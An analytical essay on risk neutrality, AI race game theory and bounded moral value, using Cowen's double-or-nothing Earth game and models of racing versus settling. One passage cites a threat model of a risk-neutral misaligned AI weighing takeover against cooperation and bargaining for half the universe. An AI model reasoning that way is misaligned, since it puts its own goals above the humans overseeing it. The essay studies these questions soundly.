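Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, applied risk neutrality to social welfare as well as money. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether a Benthamite (a utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham) should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt "very strongly" about it. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance of everything disappearing, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing.

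Bankman-Fried never plainly said yes, but his answers implied that he accepted the gamble. He asked Cowen to "take the pure hypothetical", and when Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence, he answered that it might lead instead to "an enormously valuable existence". He insisted that the second Earth be in a separate universe, because people in our own might have settled that planet eventually anyway, so the copy might not double the value. This condition makes sense for a linear valuer, who cares about the total resources available for good lives and not about how many planets are inhabited today.

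Each round multiplies the expected number of worlds by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Worlds if anything is left | Expected number of worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After ten rounds, the expected value has risen by 22%, and the chance that anyone is alive is about one in 840. The whole gain comes from that one case, in which there are 1,024 worlds.

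Each additional round adds 2% to the expected value, so someone who maximises expected value never prefers to stop. Yet a player who never stops will lose everything with probability 1, which is worse than not playing. If the game has no limit, there is no best plan, because stopping after eleven rounds beats stopping after ten, and so on. If the game has exactly ten rounds, the paradox disappears, but maximising expected value still means playing all ten, which many people would regard as reason enough to doubt the rule.

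Fearon compared a leader who prefers risk for its own sake to a compulsive gambler, whose repeated bets can be expected to eliminate the state, but he doubted that many leaders have fit this description. Cowen's game shows that risk neutrality and slightly favourable odds are enough to lead to ruin. Bankman-Fried expected something similar in business, predicting on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people trying to help the world would be overrepresented among "the most and maybe least successful".

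### What the gamble requires besides linear value

A linear valuer can refuse Cowen's game, because linear values alone do not commit anyone to gamble. Under Buchak's rule, for example, they could give a 51% chance of improvement a weight of only 0.26. The game would then be worth 0.52 worlds, and they would refuse to play even once.

Attitudes to risking money can also differ from attitudes to risking value. Trammell recommends cautious investing but notes that his argument is compatible with accepting a 51% chance of doubling the world, because the caution comes entirely from what money can buy. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes nearly the opposite position, endorsing staking an entire donation budget on a 51% double-or-nothing bet, except for the largest donors, but rejecting Bankman-Fried's answer about the Earth. It also admits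 it has no solution "once the easy escapes are closed off".

Someone who believes that two worlds are twice as good as one can also refuse the gamble because they accept a moral constraint against making such a bet on behalf of everyone else. At Bankman-Fried's sentencing for fraud in March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan called him "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life" (quoted in Cowen 2024, *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*). Kaplan also said that the customers' money was not Bankman-Fried's to use. The same complaint applies to Cowen's game, since the player stakes billions of lives without asking anyone.

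Aggregative consequentialism cannot accept this constraint as a basic principle, but a consequentialist can still adopt it as a practical safeguard. If the true chance of winning Cowen's game were 49% instead of 51%, each round would reduce the expected value. A linear power can make the same kind of mistake by overestimating its chances in a race, and powers that want to control everything have obvious motives to do so.

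Someone who refuses to keep playing Cowen's game could still gamble in a race without contradiction. The race happens once, and the winner has nothing left to double, so the chance of success stays at p instead of shrinking towards zero as it does in Cowen's game. Losing a bloodless race also leaves the galaxies to the rival, whereas losing Cowen's game destroys everything, so fear of extinction is no reason to avoid such a race.

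Neither Bankman-Fried nor any of these writers on philanthropy recommends racing for control of advanced AI for this reason, and perhaps no one has publicly defended the argument. Bankman-Fried's ethical position comes closest, but he was answering a hypothetical question about copies of the Earth. The closest match on strategy is a warning in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, which considers a risk-neutral AI system whose goals conflict with human interests and which has a 50% chance of taking over. Humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation more attractive than rebellion.

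## Why a risk-neutral longtermist may still prefer a settlement

A race for control of advanced AI could end in extinction, and then nobody would get any galaxies. The case for gambling on getting all of them assumed that racing destroys no value. A linear valuer who maximises expected value can therefore accept the rest of that case and still prefer a settlement.

### Safety before speed

Bostrom argued that his estimates of the lives lost with each second of delay in settling other galaxies do not call for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people could realistically delay settling them by only years or decades. If the resources stay usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes about 1% of them, which is also the expected loss from one percentage point of existential risk. An existential risk is one that threatens to destroy Earth-originating intelligent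 life, or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. Bostrom concluded that removing one percentage point of this risk is worth more than 10 million years of delay. This looks conservative given Ord's figure for the expansion of the universe, which implies that only about a five-hundredth of the galaxies within reach would become unreachable in that time.

At Bostrom's rate of exchange, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in 100 million. People who care mainly about those alive today would need a larger reduction, because they have a reason to hurry that total utilitarians lack. Bostrom notes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so after a ten-year pause the benefits of AI would come too late for nearly a tenth of the people alive today.

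A total utilitarian loses little value from delay but much more from giving up a large share of cosmic resources. Someone who values those resources linearly loses as much by giving up half the galaxies as by accepting a 50% chance of extinction, so following Bostrom's maxim, "Minimize existential risk!", does not require them to accept whatever share a rival offers. If they see no value in the rival's future, the rival's victory also fits the second half of Bostrom's definition of existential risk, because it permanently wastes almost all the potential value. They therefore have to count both the risk of extinction and the risk of a rival's victory when choosing between racing and settling.

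### Adding survival to the bargain

As before, let p be the chance of winning the race and s the guaranteed share, and suppose that a future run by the rival is worth nothing. Let x_r be the chance of extinction in a race and x_s the chance under a settlement. Racing is then worth (1 − x_r)p and settling is worth (1 − x_s)s, so a linear valuer settles when

(1 − x_s)s ≥ (1 − x_r)p.

Suppose extinction has a 20% chance in a race and a 10% chance under a settlement, and one power has a 60% chance of winning the race if extinction is avoided. Racing gives that power an expected 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the total resources. A settlement that gives it a share s is worth 0.9 × s, so its reservation share, the smallest it would accept, is about 53%. Its rival, with a 40% chance of winning, needs about 36%. Together they need about 89%, which leaves 11% to bargain over. If the race carried no more extinction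 risk than the settlement, they would need all of it.

The amount left over is (x_r − x_s)/(1 − x_s), regardless of which side is ahead. The table applies this formula to other levels of risk, keeping the odds at 60 to 40.

| Extinction risk in a race | Extinction risk under a settlement | Stronger side needs | Weaker side needs | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 60% | 40% | nothing |
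| 11% | 10% | 59.3% | 39.6% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 10% | 53.3% | 35.6% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 44.4% |
| 20% | 25% | 64% | 42.7% | no deal possible |

Nobody knows how likely an AI race is to end in catastrophe, but a risk of 10% or more is not outlandish. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume a 15% chance of catastrophe from racing, based on surveys of AI researchers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

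Even so, survival gives linear valuers much less room to agree than diminishing returns give other actors. The two logarithmic powers in the earlier example could agree on any split between 1% and 99%. Here the range of acceptable splits is 11 percentage points wide, and modest overconfidence can eliminate it. The two sides can still agree if each believes it has a 55% chance of winning. If each believes its chance is 60%, together they demand about 107% of the total, so they will race unless they think the race carries at least a 25% risk of extinction.

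The range is narrow partly because someone who sees no value in the rival's future loses nothing when extinction replaces the rival's victory. The 20% risk therefore lowers the stronger power's expected share by only 12 percentage points, all from cases where it would have won. If the rival's future had some value, the power would lose more from extinction and would settle for less. The same reasoning may tempt a power to demand more if it believes that the rival is reckless but its own AI would be safe. If it puts the risk from its own victory at 5%, it will demand 63% of the total, which is more than its chance of winning.

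### The cost of conflict

Fearon's argument about war has the same structure. Suppose that state A wins a war against state B with probability p, and that fighting makes A lose c_A and B lose c_B, measured as fractions of the prize. If both states are risk-neutral, they both prefer a deal to fighting when it gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. This bargaining range exists because war destroys something that a deal would save.

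Since Fearon measures these costs relative to the stakes, most of them become negligible when the prize is billions of galaxies. A war that wrecked both economies for a century would matter little to a linear valuer, provided that the winner could recover. The bargaining range stays open at this scale because extinction is a cost that grows with the prize. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses a model of this kind, in which fighting destroys a fraction d of whatever is at stake and a state's reservation share is p(1 − d). The survival model has the same form, with d equal to about 11% in the worked case.

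Other drawbacks of racing matter less to linear valuers than one might expect. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is in nobody's self-interest, partly because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser completely. If the winner would take only 80% of the resources and leave the loser 20%, the stronger side in the worked case would settle for about 50% instead of 53%, but the weaker side would demand 39% instead of 36%. This still leaves 11% to bargain over, because incomplete victory moves resources between the rivals without destroying any. The paper also argues that cooperation promises most of the benefits of racing at much lower risk. A linear valuer considers half the universe only half as good as all of it, so the case for accepting half has to rest on the lower risk.

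### How competition reduces safety

So far the danger of the race has been a given number. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offer a model of where it comes from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can get ahead by skimping on precautions. The model works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has some capability, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
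2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
5. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

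With e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which matches the assumption that the rival's future is worthless. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to another team is worth e times the safety level. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level is μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. With μ = 1, two bitter rivals each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%, while five each choose one fifth, which raises the chance to 80%.

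If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the greatest risks, because they have little chance of winning otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its margin over the second team divided by e. With full enmity (e = 1) and a margin of 0.3, it chooses 0.3, because the second team could overtake it only by abandoning all precautions, and its AI would then be certain to fail. The table gives the chance of disaster that the formulas imply when μ = 1.

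| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving the enmity reduces the danger in every column, and adding teams increases it. If capability matters more, however, extra teams can reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be weak and desperate. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams are ignorant of capabilities, because teams that do not know whether they are behind have less reason to take desperate risks. The danger also falls when skill matters more than corner-cutting. Doubling μ to 2 cuts the chance of disaster with two bitter rivals and public capabilities from 67% to 42%.

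These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions and are not forecasts. Miles Brundage, quoted in *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the collaboration chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, questions whether safety and capability trade off so simply. Customers may reward careful firms, and an AI that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful.

Still, the model shows why a linear valuer might want a deal. Two evenly matched, bitter rivals who do not know their capabilities face a 50% chance of disaster, even though each takes the danger into account. Racing is worth 0.25 to each of them. An even split with a 10% risk of extinction is worth 0.45, and at that risk each would accept a share as small as 28%.

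### Why the danger may not stop the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even extreme danger would not deter players from racing to deploy advanced AI. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy, and a catastrophe harms both, whoever causes it. A player that expects its rival to deploy anyway faces the same danger whether it deploys first or waits, so its choice depends only on the advantage of being first. Tan calls the conditions in which both players deploy despite a negative expected result the "suicide region", which grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

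Tan's result is about a player's decision when the rival's race is already under way. A settlement changes what both players do, so the danger does not cancel out of the choice between racing and settling. One of Tan's two remedies is in fact close to a settlement. If the winner must share enough of the prize with the loser, the advantage of being first shrinks and the suicide region disappears. (The other remedy makes developers liable for the harm they cause.)

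Roussel and colleagues are more optimistic about restraint without any sharing. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause, and the result depends on how bad they think losing control of AI would be. If they fear it enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it somewhat less, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. If they fear it even less, either both race or the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it. But a state pauses out of self-interest only if it considers catastrophe much worse than defeat. A linear valuer who sees no value in the rival's future considers them equally bad, so it has less reason than an ordinary government to stop while the rival continues.

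*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that research. When the risk is low, the only stable outcome is a race, and when it is high, the firms slow down together. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one such example, a leader that slows down while its rival never does earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing, but both firms would be better off if both slowed down for good.

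Patience makes joint restraint easier in this model because patient firms give more weight to the dangers that build up late in a race. Longtermists who do not discount the future are as patient as possible. However, the result may well not apply to them, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms seek profits and discount future ones, and because restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide their progress from each other.

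More competitors also make restraint harder. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Concern for survival can therefore lead linear valuers to want an agreement but not to hold back on their own.

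### Lotteries and slower races

The two sides can reduce the danger by dividing the galaxies or by holding the lottery over the whole described earlier. The lottery is better than racing once the race can destroy the prize. In the worked case, a lottery that gives the stronger side a 60% chance of everything and carries a 10% risk of extinction is worth 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, compared with 0.48 for racing. A guaranteed 60% share with the same extinction risk is also worth 0.54. A linear valuer who likes the gamble can therefore keep it and give up only the more dangerous race.

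The lottery is better than a split for anyone who values resources more than linearly. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines an agent that wants to build one enormous brain whose value grows with the square of its size, so half the universe's matter would give it only a quarter of the value of the whole. With even odds and the risks from the worked case, each of two such agents would refuse any share below two thirds, so no split could satisfy both. But each would accept a 44% chance of winning a peaceful lottery. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

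Powell makes a related point about disputes over things that nobody can divide, such as a throne. Fighting still harms both sides, so both would prefer some agreements to war, the obvious one being a lottery with the same odds as the war. Powell argues that the obstacle is that states cannot commit to honouring the result, and a lottery over the universe would face the same difficulty. A split would require a smaller sacrifice from each side, but both would still have to keep to the agreement.

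Rivals could also get most of the benefit of a lottery by agreeing on precautions or a common speed limit, provided their odds of winning stay about the same. No one would have to hand anything over after a draw. Bostrom's comparison of risk and delay implies that the lost time hardly matters to a total utilitarian. The agreement would break down if one side expected to lose its lead by slowing down, so it suits rivals who can slow down together.

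### Time to reflect and doubts about values

More time could also raise the value of the share a power ends up with. The reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter lists slower progress, and the more considered responses it allows, among the benefits of collaboration. Someone who wants to fill galaxies with good lives needs to know which lives are best, and a mistake about this, repeated across billions of galaxies, wastes most of them. Suppose a hurried winner would achieve half of the possible value per galaxy, and careful reflection under a settlement would raise this to 60%. The stronger side in the worked case would then accept a share as small as 44%, instead of 53%.

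This argument is weaker if the winner could reflect after the race. With no rivals to fear, it could wait a million years before deciding anything. The need for reflection is a reason to prefer a settlement only if the race forces irreversible decisions, such as building a flawed conception of the good into the AI systems that run everything, or if the winner would be less willing to listen once it no longer needed anyone's agreement.

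Doubt about one's own values also strengthens the case for a settlement less than it first seems to. Suppose the stronger side thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is right about what matters, and that both sets of values are linear. Someone who maximises expected value does not value a split as a hedge for its own sake, so if the race were no more dangerous than the settlement, the stronger side would still demand a 60% share. With the risks from the worked case, doubt lowers the demand only from 53% to just under 50%, because extinction would now also destroy a future under the rival that might have been good.

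Doubts about linearity make a larger difference. Suppose instead that the power gives 20% weight to a view on which even a tiny share of the galaxies secures nearly everything of value, and that it scores control of all the galaxies as 1 on both views. It would then settle for a share of about 42%. That figure depends on how one compares stakes across moral views, which is controversial. If total utilitarianism implies that astronomically more is at stake, and the power accepts this at face value, the more modest view has almost no influence on its choice.

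### When sharing power is dangerous

A settlement may not be the safer option, although the argument so far has assumed it is. If the chance of extinction is 25% under a settlement and 20% in a race, the stronger side demands 64% of the resources and the weaker side 43%. These demands add up to more than 100%, so no split can satisfy both sides.

A settlement could increase expected damage if cooperation speeds up development. In the model of *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), safety improves with the time spent on research before deployment. Developers who pool their work can deploy sooner, which raises total expected damage unless a fee makes them bear the cost of the acceleration. A settlement that divides the proceeds and shares the technology therefore also has to slow the rivals down, or it could defeat its purpose.

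Other dangers appear after the transition to advanced AI. In his paper on openness, Bostrom considers a world in which several independent powers have mature technology and attack is much easier than defence. The more powers there are, the harder it is to prevent someone from releasing an engineered organism or another unstoppable weapon. For a longtermist, x_s has to include this danger over the whole future, so even tiny annual risks matter. A one-in-ten-million chance each year of a war that destroys everything adds up to about 10% over a million years.

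Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest that it could make sense to prefer paths that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which the actor could use to stabilise the world if a coordination failure threatened catastrophe. They mention this as one option, alongside stronger global governance. For a linear valuer, the argument from survival could then count against a settlement, since a short and dangerous race might be better than a permanent standoff.

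But Bostrom and colleagues' argument for stability is a good reason to include a common authority in a settlement, and it supports racing only if rivals cannot build such an authority together. Bostrom calls a world order with a single coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level a "singleton", and notes that many people's wishes can shape what it does. Rivals could create one by treaty, with each side's share of the resources written into its rules, or they could draw lots for control of it. Bostrom and colleagues also list a race in which developers neglect safety among the catastrophic coordination failures they want to avoid.

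### What a clear leader gains from sharing

A power that is far ahead has less to gain from a deal. In his paper on openness, Bostrom explains that a leader in a tight race might have to give up its lead to complete six months of essential safety work, or to use a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. With a large lead, it could do both and stay ahead. Similarly, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level rises with its margin until it takes every precaution.

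Suppose that a power has a 95% chance of winning and that its lead keeps the extinction risk of the race down to 11%, compared with 10% under a settlement. It will demand at least 93.9% of the total, and its rival needs at least 4.9%. Only about 1% is left to bargain over, so a deal would be almost as fragile as if the race added no extinction risk. Sharing technology with the rival might increase the danger by narrowing the lead.

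The calculation changes if the laggard can make the leader's own victory more dangerous. In one scenario that Roussel and colleagues describe, the leader pauses for safety and the laggard uses the pause to catch up. The leader may then have to hurry, or the laggard may lose control of an AI system it built in haste. If this raises the extinction risk to 20%, the leader would do better to accept any share above 84%, and the laggard would stop in return for a share of a little over 4%.

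## The view that moral value has an upper limit

Concern for survival gives linear valuers a reason to settle, but they would still accept only a narrow range of deals. Bounded value, the view that moral value has an upper limit, could widen that range. If there is a limit, additional galaxies must eventually add less and less value, so a modest share could be nearly as good as the whole.

The main motive for this view is what linear valuation implies about gambles, not bargaining. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" in our solar system, where 100 billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives with hardly any suffering. If each of the roughly 10²² reachable stars could support as much good as our own, a linear valuer who maximises expected value must consider a gamble that offers a 0.001% chance of a near-best cosmic future and otherwise ends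 in extinction about 10¹⁷ times as good as a guarantee of this utopia.

Greaves and MacAskill regard this fanaticism as a possible flaw in the case for strong longtermism. An upper limit rules it out, because a gamble with probability p of success is worth at most p times the limit. A guaranteed future worth a decent fraction of the limit is therefore better than any sufficiently unlikely gamble, however large the prize.

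### The devil's deals

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every way of avoiding fanaticism has unwelcome consequences. In its main example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years but has a 99.9% chance of working, then for one that gives 100 years and has about a 99.8% chance. Each swap multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

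Every swap looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory about the value of gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness: for any sure payoff and any tiny probability, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better.
- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
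- Non-transitivity: one option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

To see why, suppose a theory is not timid. The devil can then always offer a prize large enough to justify the next small fall in probability, and enough of these falls bring the probability as close to zero as he likes. If "better than" is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

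Maximising expected value leads to recklessness if value is unbounded and to timidity if it is bounded. Suppose that t extra years have a value of 1 − e^(−t/1,000), which rises towards a limit of 1, and that someone is offered a series of swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten but adds a 0.1% risk of losing them. This person accepts four swaps and ends up with a 99.6% chance of 10,000 years. They refuse the fifth because 10,000 years already achieves more than 99.99% of the limit, so ten times as many years would add too little value to make up for the extra risk.

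Beckstead and Thomas find other cases in which timidity looks much less sensible. One starts with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose the rescue is changed so that in 99% of the cases where it goes ahead, it saves ten times as many people, and in the other 1% it saves one fewer. This seems clearly better, and so does making the same change again in the same cases. After 1,000 changes, the rescue has a 9.9% chance of saving an almost unimaginable number of people and a 0.1% chance of saving nobody instead of 1,000. A timid theory can imply that all these changes together made the rescue no better.

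In another case, historians in a utopia believe that the past was just as good, but cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already close to the limit, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. If the past was terrible, the world is far from the limit, and helping a few people adds much more. A bounded view can therefore still favor long shots. It can recommend a policy that would help a few people if the conspiracy theory is true over one that would modestly benefit everyone alive if it is false.

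Recklessness also has serious problems. The St Petersburg gamble yields 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so on a reckless theory it is better than every prize it could yield, and a winner would always want to exchange their winnings for another play. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory must either allow gambles of this kind or give up an even more basic principle. Reckless people should also prefer any chance of infinite value to any finite value. Even if our descendants were almost certain that infinite value was impossible, recklessness would require them to devote nearly all their resources to looking for it instead of building a utopia.

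The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) responds that people can set formal decision theory aside when it leads to paradox, as humans did for most of their history. This is a reasonable response to a deal with the devil, but it is less useful to rivals who must compare half the galaxies with an even chance of all of them, since that choice involves enormous values but ordinary probabilities.

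### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that recklessness is the least bad option. The paper begins with a choice between spending $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life and on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has perhaps a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems absurd but distrusts this intuition, because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1 million chance.

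One of Wilkinson's arguments relies on scale independence, the principle that multiplying every value in two gambles by the same number should not change which is better. Someone whose utility levels off before they have 1% of the accessible universe violates a version of this principle for resources. They would rather have an even chance of 0.003% of the universe than a guaranteed 0.001%, because their utility is almost linear at that scale. If the shares are multiplied by 10,000, they prefer a guaranteed 10% to an even chance of 30%.

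A second argument concerns events that nobody can change. If adding the same amount of value to every outcome can reverse someone's preference, their choice between two charities may depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson shows that people who avoid this problem but still reject fanaticism face another. If they are uncertain enough about the value of the past, a long shot can have at least as good a chance as the safe option of reaching any given total value, and a better chance of reaching some totals. They should then prefer the long shot. But they also know that if they learned the exact value of the past, they would no longer prefer it, whatever that value was. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson later defended an argument of this type against objections from Russell and Goodsell.

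These arguments are strongest against people who agree that the value of lives adds up without limit but still reject gambles with a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Wilkinson assumes for most of the paper that value is proportional to total well-being. Someone who thinks value itself has a limit rejects that assumption, so they need not accept that 10,000 times as many galaxies would be 10,000 times as good. They still have to explain why distant or ancient lives should affect a choice made today.

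A race at even odds involves no tiny probabilities, so what matters there about a limit is where it takes effect.

### Where the curve bends

Let r be the share of the accessible universe that a power controls, and suppose that its value is

v(r) = 1 − e^(−r/k).

The limit is 1, and k sets the scale at which the curve bends. A share equal to k achieves 63% of the limit, and a share five times as large achieves more than 99%. Suppose that the power has a 50% chance of winning everything and otherwise gets nothing. Its reservation share, s, is the share that is exactly as good as this gamble:

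1 − e^(−s/k) = 0.5 × (1 − e^(−1/k)).

The table gives the solution for several values of k, along with the share of the universe left to bargain over when both rivals have the same k.

| k | Part of the limit that the whole universe achieves | Reservation share | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost all | 0.7% | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | almost all | 6.9% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
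| 10 | 9.5% | 48.8% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 49.9% | 0.3% |

Value has an upper limit in every row, yet the power in the first row is easy to satisfy and the one in the last row behaves like a linear valuer. When k is 10, even the whole accessible universe yields less than a tenth of the limit, so the power never reaches the part of the curve where returns fall sharply. Caution does not require a limit either. The logarithmic powers in the earlier example would settle for 1% of the total, although a logarithm rises without limit.

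The curve would have to bend very early for a guaranteed common-sense utopia to be at least as good as a 0.001% chance of a cosmic future. If the utopia contains one star's worth of good out of 10²², k can be no larger than about 10⁻¹⁷, or 100,000 stars. A power with that k would accept about 70,000 stars instead of an even chance of everything. The power with a k of 0.01, which would accept 0.7% of the universe instead of the same even chance, would still choose the gamble over common-sense utopia.

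So people who reject that gamble because they think value is bounded should be extremely easy to satisfy in a negotiation over galaxies. But people may reject it for other reasons, such as aversion to risk about value itself or a belief that nobody may gamble with everyone's lives. We can't infer anything about k from a refusal made for such reasons.

### Doubt about the limit

Someone who is unsure whether value has a limit must combine the two views in some way. Beckstead and Thomas apply Harsanyi's theorem to this problem, with moral theories in place of individuals. If the theories and the person all follow expected utility theory, and the person respects the Pareto principle across the theories they find credible, the person's utility must be a weighted sum of the theories' utilities. If any theory's utility is unbounded, the sum is too, and the person must be reckless however little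 credence they give that theory. Beckstead and Thomas note that one could treat this as an objection to the method. A person who follows only the theory they find most credible avoids the result.

In a race for a finite universe, however, the weights matter more than whether the sum is bounded. Suppose that a power gives equal weight to linear valuation and to the bounded view with a k of 0.01, and that control of everything counts as 1 on both. If it had even odds of winning the race, it would settle for about 3.4% of the universe. If it gave the linear view ten times as much weight as the bounded one, it would demand 45%.

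Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that giving both views the same score for the best outcome has an absurd consequence. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone using this method would then have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight, even in choices whose effects were already known. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that, under the more plausible methods, more is at stake on the unbounded view, at least between futures that are better than extinction. They also call such comparisons "very thorny", and no method is generally accepted. A power with mixed views could therefore defend very different demands without changing its credence in either view.

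### Good lives elsewhere in the universe

Proponents of this view must also say what the limit applies to. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider two possibilities, the value of the entire universe and the difference humanity makes to it, and find problems with both.

The universe beyond our reach is vast and probably contains many other civilisations. If the limit applies to the total value of the whole universe, humanity can change that total only slightly. A smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough interval, so Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the value of humanity's part of the universe is nearly proportional to the resources in it, even though total value has an upper limit.

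Whether this follows depends on the shape of the curve. Let T be all the good in the universe, measured in units of a fully settled accessible universe. The next table compares two curves that both level off early. It assumes that the odds are even and that the loser adds nothing to the good that already exists elsewhere.

| Good that already exists elsewhere | Reservation share if value is T/(T + 0.01) | Reservation share if value is 1 − e^(−T/0.01) |
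|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 9.0% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 33% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 48% | 0.7% |

With the first curve, as Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, the power moves to a flatter and straighter part of the curve as the amount of good elsewhere grows, and begins to bargain like a linear valuer. The exponential curve does not straighten, because good lives elsewhere reduce the value of every possible gain by the same factor and so do not affect the comparison between a sure share and a gamble. To be nearly linear over humanity's part, the exponential curve would have to bend only at the scale of the universe.

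The argument therefore does not apply to the exponential curve, but the curve has a serious drawback. If the good elsewhere equals that of one fully settled accessible universe, the curve shrinks every gain by a factor of more than 10⁴³. The power would still prefer 1% of the galaxies to an even chance of them all, but it would see almost nothing at stake. A small disadvantage of negotiating, or slight credence in another moral theory, could easily determine its choice instead. On this view, nothing humanity does has any value if the universe already contains infinite good.

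The alternative is to apply the limit only to the difference that humanity makes. Whether aliens exist then doesn't affect what humanity's galaxies are worth, and a low limit gives a power a strong reason to settle. But Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views violate stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. Wilkinson calls it "overwhelmingly plausible" that a dominant option is better, and this principle is compatible with a good deal of risk aversion.

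To see the conflict, suppose there is a 50% chance that distant aliens have filled 10 galaxies with good lives and a 50% chance that they have filled none. Humanity must choose between two plans without knowing how many galaxies the aliens have filled.

| Plan | Humanity fills if aliens filled none | Humanity fills if aliens filled 10 | Possible totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 10 or 20 |
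| Uneven | 21 | 1 | 21 or 11 |

The uneven plan leads to a total of 11 or 21 good galaxies with equal probability, and the steady plan leads to 10 or 20. Anyone who cares only about how much good the universe contains should choose the uneven plan. But if the value of humanity's contribution levels off at around 10 galaxies, the steady plan is better, since it guarantees 10 from humanity.

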